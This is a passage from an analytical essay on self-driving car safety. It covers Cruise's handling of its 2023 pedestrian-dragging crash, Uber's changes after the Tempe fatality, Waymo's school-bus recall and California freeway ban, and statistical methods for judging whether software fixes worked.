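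Vogt resigned. Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million in California and had offered to pay $75,000. Cruise later settled with the Public Utilities Commission for $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

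Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. Its best argument was that Cruise had given the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials the day after the crash. Trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when either could have told the DMV about it. Another agency did tell the DMV.

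Some evidence counts against this view. Two interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague had felt relieved after the DMV meeting, and one quoted the colleague as saying "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission concerned NHTSA and does not prove that anyone planned to deceive the DMV, but it is much more serious than the poor judgement and bad internet connections described in the company-commissioned report.

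The case that Cruise misled the press is simpler. Its leaders knew the public account was incomplete, and its communications staff kept repeating a statement they knew was false.

### The Dallas crash of August 2026

Less than three years later, in the Dallas crash, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw them into a Waymo's lane. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reported the death the next morning.

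The crash Waymo described differs from the San Francisco crash in two important ways. Waymo said its car was already slowing when the man was thrown towards it, because it had detected him entering the road on the far side and he might have continued into its lane. Waymo also said the car stopped immediately afterwards, whereas Cruise's car stopped and then moved off again.

This does not show that Waymo has solved the problem that Cruise's software failed to handle. Waymo's car slowed for a man who might walk into its path, which is easier to predict than a man being thrown there by another vehicle. It is also unclear whether a rule about collisions kept the car still afterwards. In both crashes, though, the danger began before the person entered the robotaxi's lane, and slowing down early was a good response even though the outcome was uncertain.

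Waymo told police and the public how fast its car was going, how far away the man was when the car detected him, and how the car responded. Security-camera footage showed him leaving a shop and stepping into the road, but the press accounts do not mention any release of the car's own logs or video. Alvarez reports that the commentator Brad Templeton thinks Waymo's openness sets the case apart from Cruise's.

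The comparison is fair, but the Dallas facts were much easier to disclose. Cruise also quickly publicised the part of its crash that another driver caused. A better test of a company's openness is whether it volunteers facts that make its own car look bad, and Waymo's account of Dallas includes none.

Police said nobody was at fault, but that legal judgment doesn't settle whether the software could have done better. It is unclear whether any federal agency is investigating. The news reports don't mention an inquiry, and the NTSB's published list of its automated-driving cases predates the crash.

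### What company-commissioned reports are worth

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent had access that few outsiders could get. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Exponent inspected the car, went through its data frame by frame and questioned the engineers who had built the system. Exponent finished about ten weeks after the crash and the lawyers finished six weeks later, whereas the NTSB took twenty months to investigate the Tempe crash.

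The lawyers also embarrassed Cruise, their client, by publishing private messages, naming executives and describing the permit suspension as a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise gave up part of its legal privilege to release their findings. Much of the evidence against Cruise comes from this report, so it should not be dismissed as public relations.

The investigation's scope was a bigger weakness. After losing its permits, Cruise hired the law firm mainly to examine the company's dealings with regulators and the media. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. So neither firm was asked to explain why Cruise had allowed a car to drive off after hitting a possible pedestrian, or who had approved that choice. The NTSB asked Uber similar questions but did not investigate the Cruise crash.

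The law firm interviewed no regulators, although the main dispute was about what they had seen. Its lawyers learned of the two remote operators only after Cruise's cost-cutting layoffs in December. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. Several contractors who had been at the scene were also unavailable. A company that wants a full investigation should arrange interviews with witnesses before it lays them off.

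Redactions limit what readers can check. Most of Exponent's analysis of the software's behaviour after the collision is blank, and so is much of its description of how the software chose between types of stop. The report also redacts which direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Koopman thinks she may have been heading back towards the Cruise car's lane, which would have given its software another reason to slow down.

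Cruise paid both firms. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from the university's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. It also objected to talk of "restoring" trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible, but considers the basic facts reliable enough to learn from.

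The measurements in a company's own investigation are more dependable than the judgements built on them, especially when the measurements count against the company. For example, Exponent's report reaches a conclusion about human drivers that favours Cruise, but its figure of 0.78 seconds was not blacked out, so outsiders can use it to show that the conclusion is too broad. They can't examine the rules that let the car move again in the same way, because those were blacked out.

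## Changing the software and the way it is tested

Uber did not test self-driving cars on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash. In that time it changed the software, the way it ran road tests and the organisation in charge of both. Some of the changes repaired faults that had contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death, and Uber intended others to protect people from faults its engineers had not yet found.

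### The software

To address the wrong path predictions, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's list of technical changes includes no specific repair for the changing labels themselves, although the NTSB's factual report on Uber's operations mentions better detection of pedestrians and bicycles. Keeping the earlier positions is probably the more valuable repair, because the software could then predict a sensible path even when the label was wrong.

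In *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, Brad Templeton picked out two more changes from Uber's 2018 safety report. Uber had reduced latency, the delay between sensing something and acting on it, and had improved how the software represents its uncertainty about where things will go. Software that considers several possible paths can slow down for a person who will probably stay put but might move.

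The other fixes affected the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the one-second pause and testing the effect, then removing the pause entirely. The software could now brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³. These changes addressed Uber's decision to leave emergencies to the operator. On their own, they would have made the Tempe impact much less severe but probably would not have prevented it.

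Uber also changed its cars so that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on whether a person or the software was driving. This restored the most independent of the missing safeguards and may have been the most useful technical change. When Uber's and Volvo's systems both trigger emergency braking, which one takes priority depends on the circumstances.

Templeton noticed that Uber's report described an alert for when the system hands back control, but none for when it detects a danger while it is still driving. A danger alert matters less now that the car no longer waits for the operator, but it would still help an operator who is looking away while the car brakes too gently.

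### The people in the car

Uber renamed its operators "mission specialists" and changed most of their working conditions.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely reviewed video | A camera detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
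| Training | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and assessment before driving a test car, then yearly recertification |
| Health and drugs | Drug-testing policy applied inconsistently | Medical examination, and drug tests before hiring and at random |

The second person and the camera addressed automation complacency and weak supervision, two of the contributing factors the NTSB identified. The driver now only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the passenger took notes and also watched the road. According to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*, if the car encountered something it could not handle, such as a closed road, the driver took control and the passenger reported it.

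The shorter shifts are sensible, but they would not have helped in Tempe, because Rafaela Vasquez was 39 minutes into her trip and the new limit is two hours.

The camera would certainly have caught her longest glance. It might have missed many of the others, because most of those in the last three minutes lasted less than three seconds. The NTSB doesn't say whether the camera added up short glances, which Ford's system failed to do in San Antonio.

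Templeton thought the monitoring could also backfire, because employees who are constantly watched may become afraid and look for ways round it. Nobody can pay attention all the time, so Templeton suggested letting drivers take short "eye breaks" while the passenger covers for them, and telling headquarters only when somebody falls below an expected standard. Uber told the NTSB that it used the camera for coaching. If operators believed this, they would have had less reason to try to get round the camera.

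### The organisation

Uber moved responsibility for safety from its head of operations to a new, separate department under an experienced safety manager. The operational safety and training teams joined this department, so they no longer answered to the people who developed and tested the cars. This addressed the inadequate risk assessment that the NTSB had found.

Uber also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee raise a problem and ask for testing to stop. A formal channel would have made a warning like Robbie Miller's email harder to overlook, but employees could not order a halt themselves.

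The largest planned change was a safety management system (SMS) covering the whole organisation. It has four parts: a safety policy, a way of assessing and controlling risks, ongoing checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication. For example, a company with a working SMS would have assessed the risk before removing the second operator, then checked the video to see whether the remaining operators were coping.

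An outside review of Uber's safety culture had recommended a safety management system (SMS). Many of the review's recommendations would suit other developers too, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*. When NTSB investigators visited in May 2019, Uber's SMS was "in its infancy", and the company expected to need four or five years to complete it.

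The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, and its only recommendation to Uber was to finish the SMS. It was otherwise cautious, finding that the new supervision and the plan for an SMS were beginning to address the deficiencies that contributed to the crash.

### The return to the road

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, a few days after Pennsylvania gave permission (Sherman, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*, 2018). Billington (2018) described two Volvos driving a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two specialists in each and no passengers. Uber planned to run them only in daylight, on weekdays and in good weather (Associated Press, *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh*, 2018). In Tempe, Uber had tested at up to 45 mph, at night and in most weather.

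The lower speed made it much easier to stop in time. With the new braking limits, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 11 metres from 25 mph. Without braking, it would cover those distances in 1.6 seconds and 1.0 second respectively. The Tempe software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so a car that recognised it that late at 25 mph could still stop before reaching the pedestrian. Under the old jerk limit, it would have needed 16 metres and would have hit her at about 14 mph, even without the one-second delay.

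Some people at Uber thought 25 mph was too fast. The Drive's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Will Return to Public Roads in Limited Capacity* relayed a New York Times report on internal emails from November 2018. Brandon Basso, a director in the self-driving division, wrote that to match a human's reaction time at 25 mph, the cars would have to drive 20% slower, at 20 mph. A week later Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division, announced that testing would resume at 25 mph. Employees worried that Uber was taking shortcuts to meet internal targets. Uber replied that safety was its top priority and that its return to public roads depended on passing its track tests.

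Basso's figure allows a rough estimate of the software's reaction time. If a person takes one second to react and both cars brake at 7 m/s², the software must take about 1.6 seconds to react for its car to stop from 20 mph in the same distance as the person's car from 25 mph. That delay would have mattered in an emergency, though Basso's comparison left out the protection provided by Volvo's braking and two attentive people. The emails are better evidence that the division still had trouble, eight months after the crash, separating safety decisions from its timetable.

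Uber expanded more slowly than it had planned. By June 2019 it was doing most of its development at a 54-acre test track in Pittsburgh and hoped to test self-driving cars in San Francisco and Toronto later that year, according to FenderBender's *Inside Uber's Secret AV Test Facility* (2019). When the NTSB adopted its report that November, Uber was still driving the one-mile loop.

Returning to public roads in stages limits the harm a remaining fault can do, but it also limits what the developer can learn. Driving round Pittsburgh at 25 mph in daylight could not show how the software would respond to a person crossing a dark road ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph, so Uber needed to test that in simulation and on a track.

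### From one crash to many tests

To turn a crash into a test, engineers have to rebuild the scene. They can replay the recorded sensor data, which reproduces exactly what confused the classifier. But the recording stops being accurate as soon as the new software brakes, because the car is then somewhere the original car never was. In a simulated street the car can move freely, but a simulated pedestrian may be easier to recognise than Herzberg was. If the simulator supplies a correctly labelled pedestrian, the test leaves out the first failure, which was the misclassification. One solution is to use the simulated street but give the prediction software the labels recorded in Tempe, in the same order and at the same times.

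The next step is to vary the scene. Uber's *Power On* describes how the company's data teams used recordings of pedestrians on real streets to decide what to vary. They measured how fast people walked, how quickly they started and stopped, how much they zigzagged and how they jaywalked, then set high and low values for each. They ran hundreds of variations of a scenario and plotted the results along three dimensions, with a green dot for each pass and a red dot for each failure. The boundary between the colours marked the limit of the conditions the software could handle.

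An example shows what this adds to a rerun of the original crash. Suppose Uber had made only the emergency repairs, so that the car brakes at once and with the new jerk limit. The software still doesn't predict that anyone will cross, and reacts only when somebody steps into the car's lane. Suppose also that, if it didn't brake, the car would reach the person's path when they were two metres into the lane. Someone moving at *w* metres per second then gives the software 2/*w* seconds of warning. To stop in time, the car needs 1.0 second of warning at 25 mph, 1.3 seconds at 35 mph and 1.6 seconds at 45 mph. The table gives the author's estimates of the car's speed when it reaches the person's path.

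| Pedestrian's speed | Warning | Car at 25 mph | Car at 35 mph | Car at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s (slow walk) | 2.0 s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 1.4 m/s (normal walk) | 1.4 s | Stops | Stops | 16 mph |
| 1.8 m/s (brisk walk) | 1.1 s | Stops | 14 mph | 27 mph |
| 3.0 m/s (run) | 0.7 s | 15 mph | 26 mph | 36 mph |

The car fails to stop in half of the twelve cases. With the tracking history restored, the software can recognise a crossing while the person is still in the next lane. If it does so as soon as the person enters that lane, about 3.6 metres earlier, it has 1.9 seconds of warning even when the person is running, and the car stops in all twelve cases. An engineer who tested only a pedestrian walking at normal pace and a car travelling at 25 mph would have seen both versions pass and might have concluded that the emergency repairs were enough.

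Engineers need to set the pass criteria before they run the tests, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the software does. For the Tempe family of test scenes, a reasonable standard is that the car avoids hitting a person if it can stop in time, and otherwise hits them at close to the lowest speed the brakes allow. The family also needs scenes in which the car should not brake hard, such as one with a person waiting on the median or a cyclist riding along the next lane, because otherwise software that stopped for everything would pass every test.

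The tests then become regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to the software. Rerunning them is especially important for software that learns from examples, because training a classifier to recognise people pushing bicycles may make it worse at recognising something else. Hiding some of the variations from the developers is also wise, because they may otherwise tune the software to the tests, perhaps without meaning to.

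Engineers should also run a sample of the cases on the test track with a real car and a dummy. Uber used its track to connect simulated results to the physical world. If the real car hits a dummy that the simulated car avoided, the engineers can't trust the other tests the car passed in simulation until they know why the results differed.

### Repairing only the last crash

The hardest step is looking for other situations that share the weakness, and which ones engineers think of depends on how they describe it. If they decide that the software failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, they will collect more pictures of people with bicycles. They will also think of a cyclist who gets off to walk, a passenger stepping out of a car, and a child who disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side if they decide that the software discarded its record of an object's movement whenever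 it reclassified the object.

Uber reran the Tempe crash with newer software, which avoided Herzberg, but this could not show how widely the repair worked. In *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), Philip Koopman objects more broadly that the development process in Uber's 2018 report emphasised fixing bugs found in testing. He knew of no field in which that alone had produced acceptably safe software for life-critical uses. Uber's diagram of the process omitted requirements, architecture and design, though Koopman acknowledged that Uber might be doing more than the diagram showed. The crash gives his objection some support, because two of the faults were probably missing requirements.

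Developers can also base tests on other companies' incidents. Templeton describes a Waymo safety driver who fell asleep and brushed the pedals with his feet. The system registered this as a request for manual control and switched off, which left nobody driving. Uber's system also handed over control when the driver touched the pedals. Investigators in Tempe had no reason to look for this problem, because Vasquez was awake, but a developer could test for it in an afternoon on a closed track.

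Engineers must also decide which failures to ignore. Uber's data teams wrote that a failed variation might call for better software or, if the situation was unrealistic, for a better scenario. Changing the scenario is reasonable when a simulated pedestrian runs faster than any human can. But this option also gives a company under pressure an easy way to dismiss an awkward result, much as Cruise's staff dismissed the sequence that led to the San Francisco dragging. A developer can reduce this risk by having somebody outside the software team approve the removal of each scenario.

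### Missed hazards and false braking

A car that brakes for everything will not miss a hazard, but other drivers will run into the back of it. A simple rule for when to brake compares the harm from failing to brake when a person steps in front of the car (*M*) with the harm from braking needlessly (*F*). If *p* is the probability that a person will step in front of the car, the car should brake when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake when *p* is above about 1%.

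Even good software will often stop needlessly, because most people near a road stay out of the car's way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 1,000 people for each one who steps in front of it. If the software brakes for 99% of those who step out and 1% of the others, it makes about ten needless stops for every necessary one. Engineers could make it less sensitive, so that it brakes for only 0.1% of the others, but it might then brake for only 90% of the people who step out.

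Uber's one-second delay was a crude way to make the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Keeping the tracking history is better than moving the threshold because more accurate predictions can reduce both at once.

A car can also respond in proportion to its uncertainty. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² for one second while it works out what a pedestrian is doing, it slows from 45 mph to about 40.5 mph. That shortens a subsequent emergency stop from 32 metres to 27. If the pedestrian stays put, the passengers lose little time and the driver behind isn't startled. Frequent hesitation is still annoying, and a product manager who wants smooth rides may object, as the pressures inside Uber before the crash suggest.

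Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms at 25 mph. This is encouraging but is weak evidence about higher speeds. A car at 25 mph does not have to brake hard until a possible hazard is 11 metres away, and by then its sensors have a good view. At 45 mph it has to decide whether to brake when the hazard is 32 metres away, and more can change before it gets there. Uber would have had to measure false alarms again each time it raised the speed.

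### How developers describe the process

Uber published its first safety report in November 2018 and a framework for a safety case in July 2019. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Quartz called Uber's framework the industry's first and reported that the company wanted other developers to join in. The framework rested on five principles, which an Uber engineer listed in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019): the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

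In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019), the software engineer Martyn Thomas objected that Uber had published its goals without saying what evidence would show that it had met them. Thomas wanted to see one of the hardest goals worked out in detail, and asked why Uber had not started from the methods of companies such as Airbus and Siemens. For the Tempe crash, the relevant goal would be "the car responds safely to jaywalkers". The evidence would be something like the table above, with thousands of cases instead of twelve, together with track results showing that the simulator could be trusted.

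Other developers describe a similar combination of tests. *Waymo’s Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that simulation, closed-course tests and public-road tests are "in constant interaction", with each informing the others. Aurora (2022), a developer of self-driving trucks and cars, also described virtual, track and road testing, along with its use of safety performance indicators, which are measurements that give early warning of problems.

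More recent documents give more emphasis to what happens around the tests. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has separate sections on testing, deciding whether to release software, safety performance indicators and responding to incidents. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), from another robotaxi developer, divides its latest developments into organisational, vehicle and operational safety. This resembles the division of Uber's changes after Tempe and suggests that developers now accept that software is only part of the problem.

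Uber now offers rides in other companies' self-driving cars. Its *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) includes guidance for these partners on verification and validation as they move towards driving with nobody in the car. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification suits the real world. Uber's software in Tempe would have failed validation even though it would have passed much of verification.

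All of these are companies' accounts of their own methods. The companies report that turning road experience into tests has become normal practice, but their accounts don't establish how well a company chooses its scenarios or how often its managers release software that has failed one.

### What became of Uber's programme

In August 2020 Uber updated its safety report and promised to publish more safety information. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) described the update as Uber's first major attempt to answer critics since the NTSB's findings. Less than four months later Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now lists Uber among the companies whose links NHTSA has removed because they are no longer active.

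Some of Uber's safety work continued at Aurora after the sale. Nat Beuse, who had headed safety at Uber's division, later presented Aurora's safety case framework. He told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that the framework's claims covered the whole life of a vehicle, from testing to deployment, and that Aurora could adapt them for cars with an operator behind the wheel. The main headings of Aurora's 2025 report also closely follow four of the five principles Uber used in 2019.

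This is evidence that people in the industry found the ideas useful, but not that the changes made Uber's cars safe. The SMS was due to be complete by 2024, and Uber sold the division long before anyone could judge the finished system. The software went to a company with its own system, so no one can follow the repaired version through years of driving.

The early road tests were also too small to show whether Uber's changes had reduced the risk of a fatal crash. If two cars each drove 100 miles every weekday, they would cover about 52,000 miles in a year. The Tempe fleet had driven its loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, with one death. At that rate, two cars driving the Pittsburgh loop for a year would have had less than a one in ten chance of a fatal crash even if Uber had changed nothing, and driving slowly in daylight would have lowered the chance further.

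## Checking whether a fix worked

Waymo's fleet is large enough for outsiders to see what happens after a fix, unlike Uber's few test cars in Pittsburgh. In November 2025 Waymo changed its software to stop its robotaxis from driving past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. The robotaxis kept doing it, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into why.

Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, but the fault is a better case for studying repairs than most fatal crashes. The cars meet school buses every school day, so a failed repair shows up within weeks.

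### How the cars came to pass school buses

Drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. In Atlanta in autumn 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator drove around a stopped bus, passing close to students getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an evaluation on 17 October. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA reasoned that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

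Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include buses. The feature had caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September,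 and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that the cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed new software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November.

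### What a passed test leaves out

Waymo wrote that it installed the repair after "successful validation" but did not describe the validation. Suppose it consisted of simulated encounters with school buses and the software passed every one.

That would show how the software behaves in the situations its engineers thought of. The failure rate on the road also depends on how often each situation occurs, and on the situations that nobody simulated. If situation *i* makes up a share *fᵢ* of all encounters with stopped school buses, and the software fails in it with probability *pᵢ*, then the overall failure rate is

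*f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …*

Engineers can use simulation to eliminate every type of failure they know about and still miss the most common one. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated situations cover 98% of real encounters with stopped school buses, and that the software handles all of these but fails in half of the other 2%. It would pass every test but fail in 1% of real encounters. Each week, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses would commit ten violations.

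An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, shows what a missing situation can look like. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

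The software at first did what the repair was meant to make it do, but then acted on a wrong answer from a person. A simulation would miss this failure if its simulated agents always answered correctly, so Waymo would also need to test real agents, perhaps by sending them recorded scenes and counting their mistakes. It would have to decide, too, whether one wrong answer should be enough to send a car past a bus with flashing lights.

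Five other vehicles passed the same bus. That is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, but not to whether the repair worked. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

### Who checks

The manufacturer chooses, tests and reports a recall remedy, and NHTSA does not approve it in advance. Before Waymo filed its recall, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix for the Austin incidents and whether it would recall the cars.

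After a recall, the manufacturer sends NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to a letter the agency sent Waymo about a later recall. The reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when owners have to take their cars to a dealer. Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall, so its completion rate was 100% from the start, whether or not the update worked.

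NHTSA can check whether a recall fixed a defect by opening a recall query. It opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 and closed its earlier evaluation. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query doesn't mean NHTSA has found the repair inadequate, but it could lead the agency to demand another recall.

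The repair did not cure the problem, because the cars kept passing school buses after it. But it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though the majority came after the repair. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA could count incidents for much longer afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in nine school weeks before the repair and 25 in 25 school weeks after it (invented numbers again), most of the incidents came after the repair, but the weekly rate fell by more than half. Schools and reporters were also watching Waymo more closely by then, which may have raised the count. Working out the true change requires the number of incidents and the amount of driving in each period, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

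The NTSB is investigating the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin, with the school district and Waymo as parties. It has also looked into a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The investigation was still open in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman predicted that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, so 2027 at the earliest. Waymo may have replaced the software many times by then.

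Recall queries can take a long time too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen checks that drivers using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, were paying attention. NHTSA opened a query in April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the remedy. It also objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. The query was still open more than a year later. A Tesla remedy also has to change how customers behave, so it is harder to check than a change to Waymo's own cars.

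### How much driving a check needs

The more miles vehicles drive without an incident after a fix, the stronger the evidence that it worked. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of driving that far without an incident would be less than 5%.

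NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads for 2024, and its early figures for 2025 were slightly lower. Assuming a national rate of 1.1, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles, without a death to show that its rate was below the national average.

Illegally passing a school bus is much more frequent. Waymo received 12 citations in just over seven weeks, when its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The table gives the author's estimates of the driving needed for each check.

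| What the check should show | Miles without an incident | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus citations below their 2025 rate | 3.7 million | 13 days |
| School-bus citations at least 90% below that rate | 37 million | 18 weeks |
| Deaths below the national average | 273 million | 2.6 years |
| Deaths at least 90% below the average | 2.7 billion | 26 years |

The school-bus rows count only driving in term time, when school buses are running. Encounters with stopped buses would be a better measure than miles. If a fleet met 3,000 stopped school buses without passing one, the upper bound on its chance of passing a stopped bus would be 0.1% per encounter, however far it had driven.

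Even a good system is also unlikely to go 273 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the national death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would have to drive about 430 million miles in total to pass the same check.

The same method helps to judge Waymo's reply to the recall query. The company said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November. At the 2025 rate of 1.6 citations a week, Waymo would have expected more than 30 in that time. With none, the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is about 90% below the 2025 rate.

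If the authorities were still issuing citations as readily as before, this is good evidence that something improved. It is poor evidence that the recall repair worked, though, because the cars kept passing buses for months after Waymo installed it. The improvement may have come from later software changes, better remote assistance, or a decision to keep cars away from schools at certain hours. NHTSA had asked whether Waymo would stop operating at the times the Austin district requested, which would protect children but leave the software untested.

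### California's freeway order

Waymo has had to fix its freeway driving twice in 2026. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active roadworks.

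Waymo halted freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It wrote in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The April measures might have passed any test based on the Phoenix incidents, because the Bay Area cars entered the roadworks in a different way.

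The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every car had the software by 29 June. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return of the service in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

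California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. It restricted the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits because it said Waymo's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department had adopted stronger enforcement rules in April, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

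The department acted largely because the earlier repair had failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the 18 May incidents. The order is narrower than the one that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, so it can gather evidence on a new repair without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car.

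The order was still in force in mid-November, with no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requires more than showing that the cars would now avoid the Burlingame closure. The June repair improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles only when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, so it may not have covered the patrol cars on Interstate 280.

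Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if both claims are true, they don't cast doubt on the department's decision. Freeway roadworks make up a small part of the fleet's driving, so the cars could do badly there with little effect on the fleet's overall crash rate. The people working at those sites would bear nearly all the added risk.

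These incidents also show a limit of the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that incidents are independent. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and there were seven incursions on one day in May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If 1,000 cars pass the same ten closures safely, that is closer to ten tests than to 10,000, so Waymo should count different closures as well as miles in its evidence.

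### Near misses, violations and hard braking

Deaths are too rare to show whether most fixes worked, so developers also count leading indicators, which are frequent events that may warn of serious crashes. Common examples are near misses, traffic violations and hard braking. A developer might count a near miss whenever two road users come within one second of colliding.

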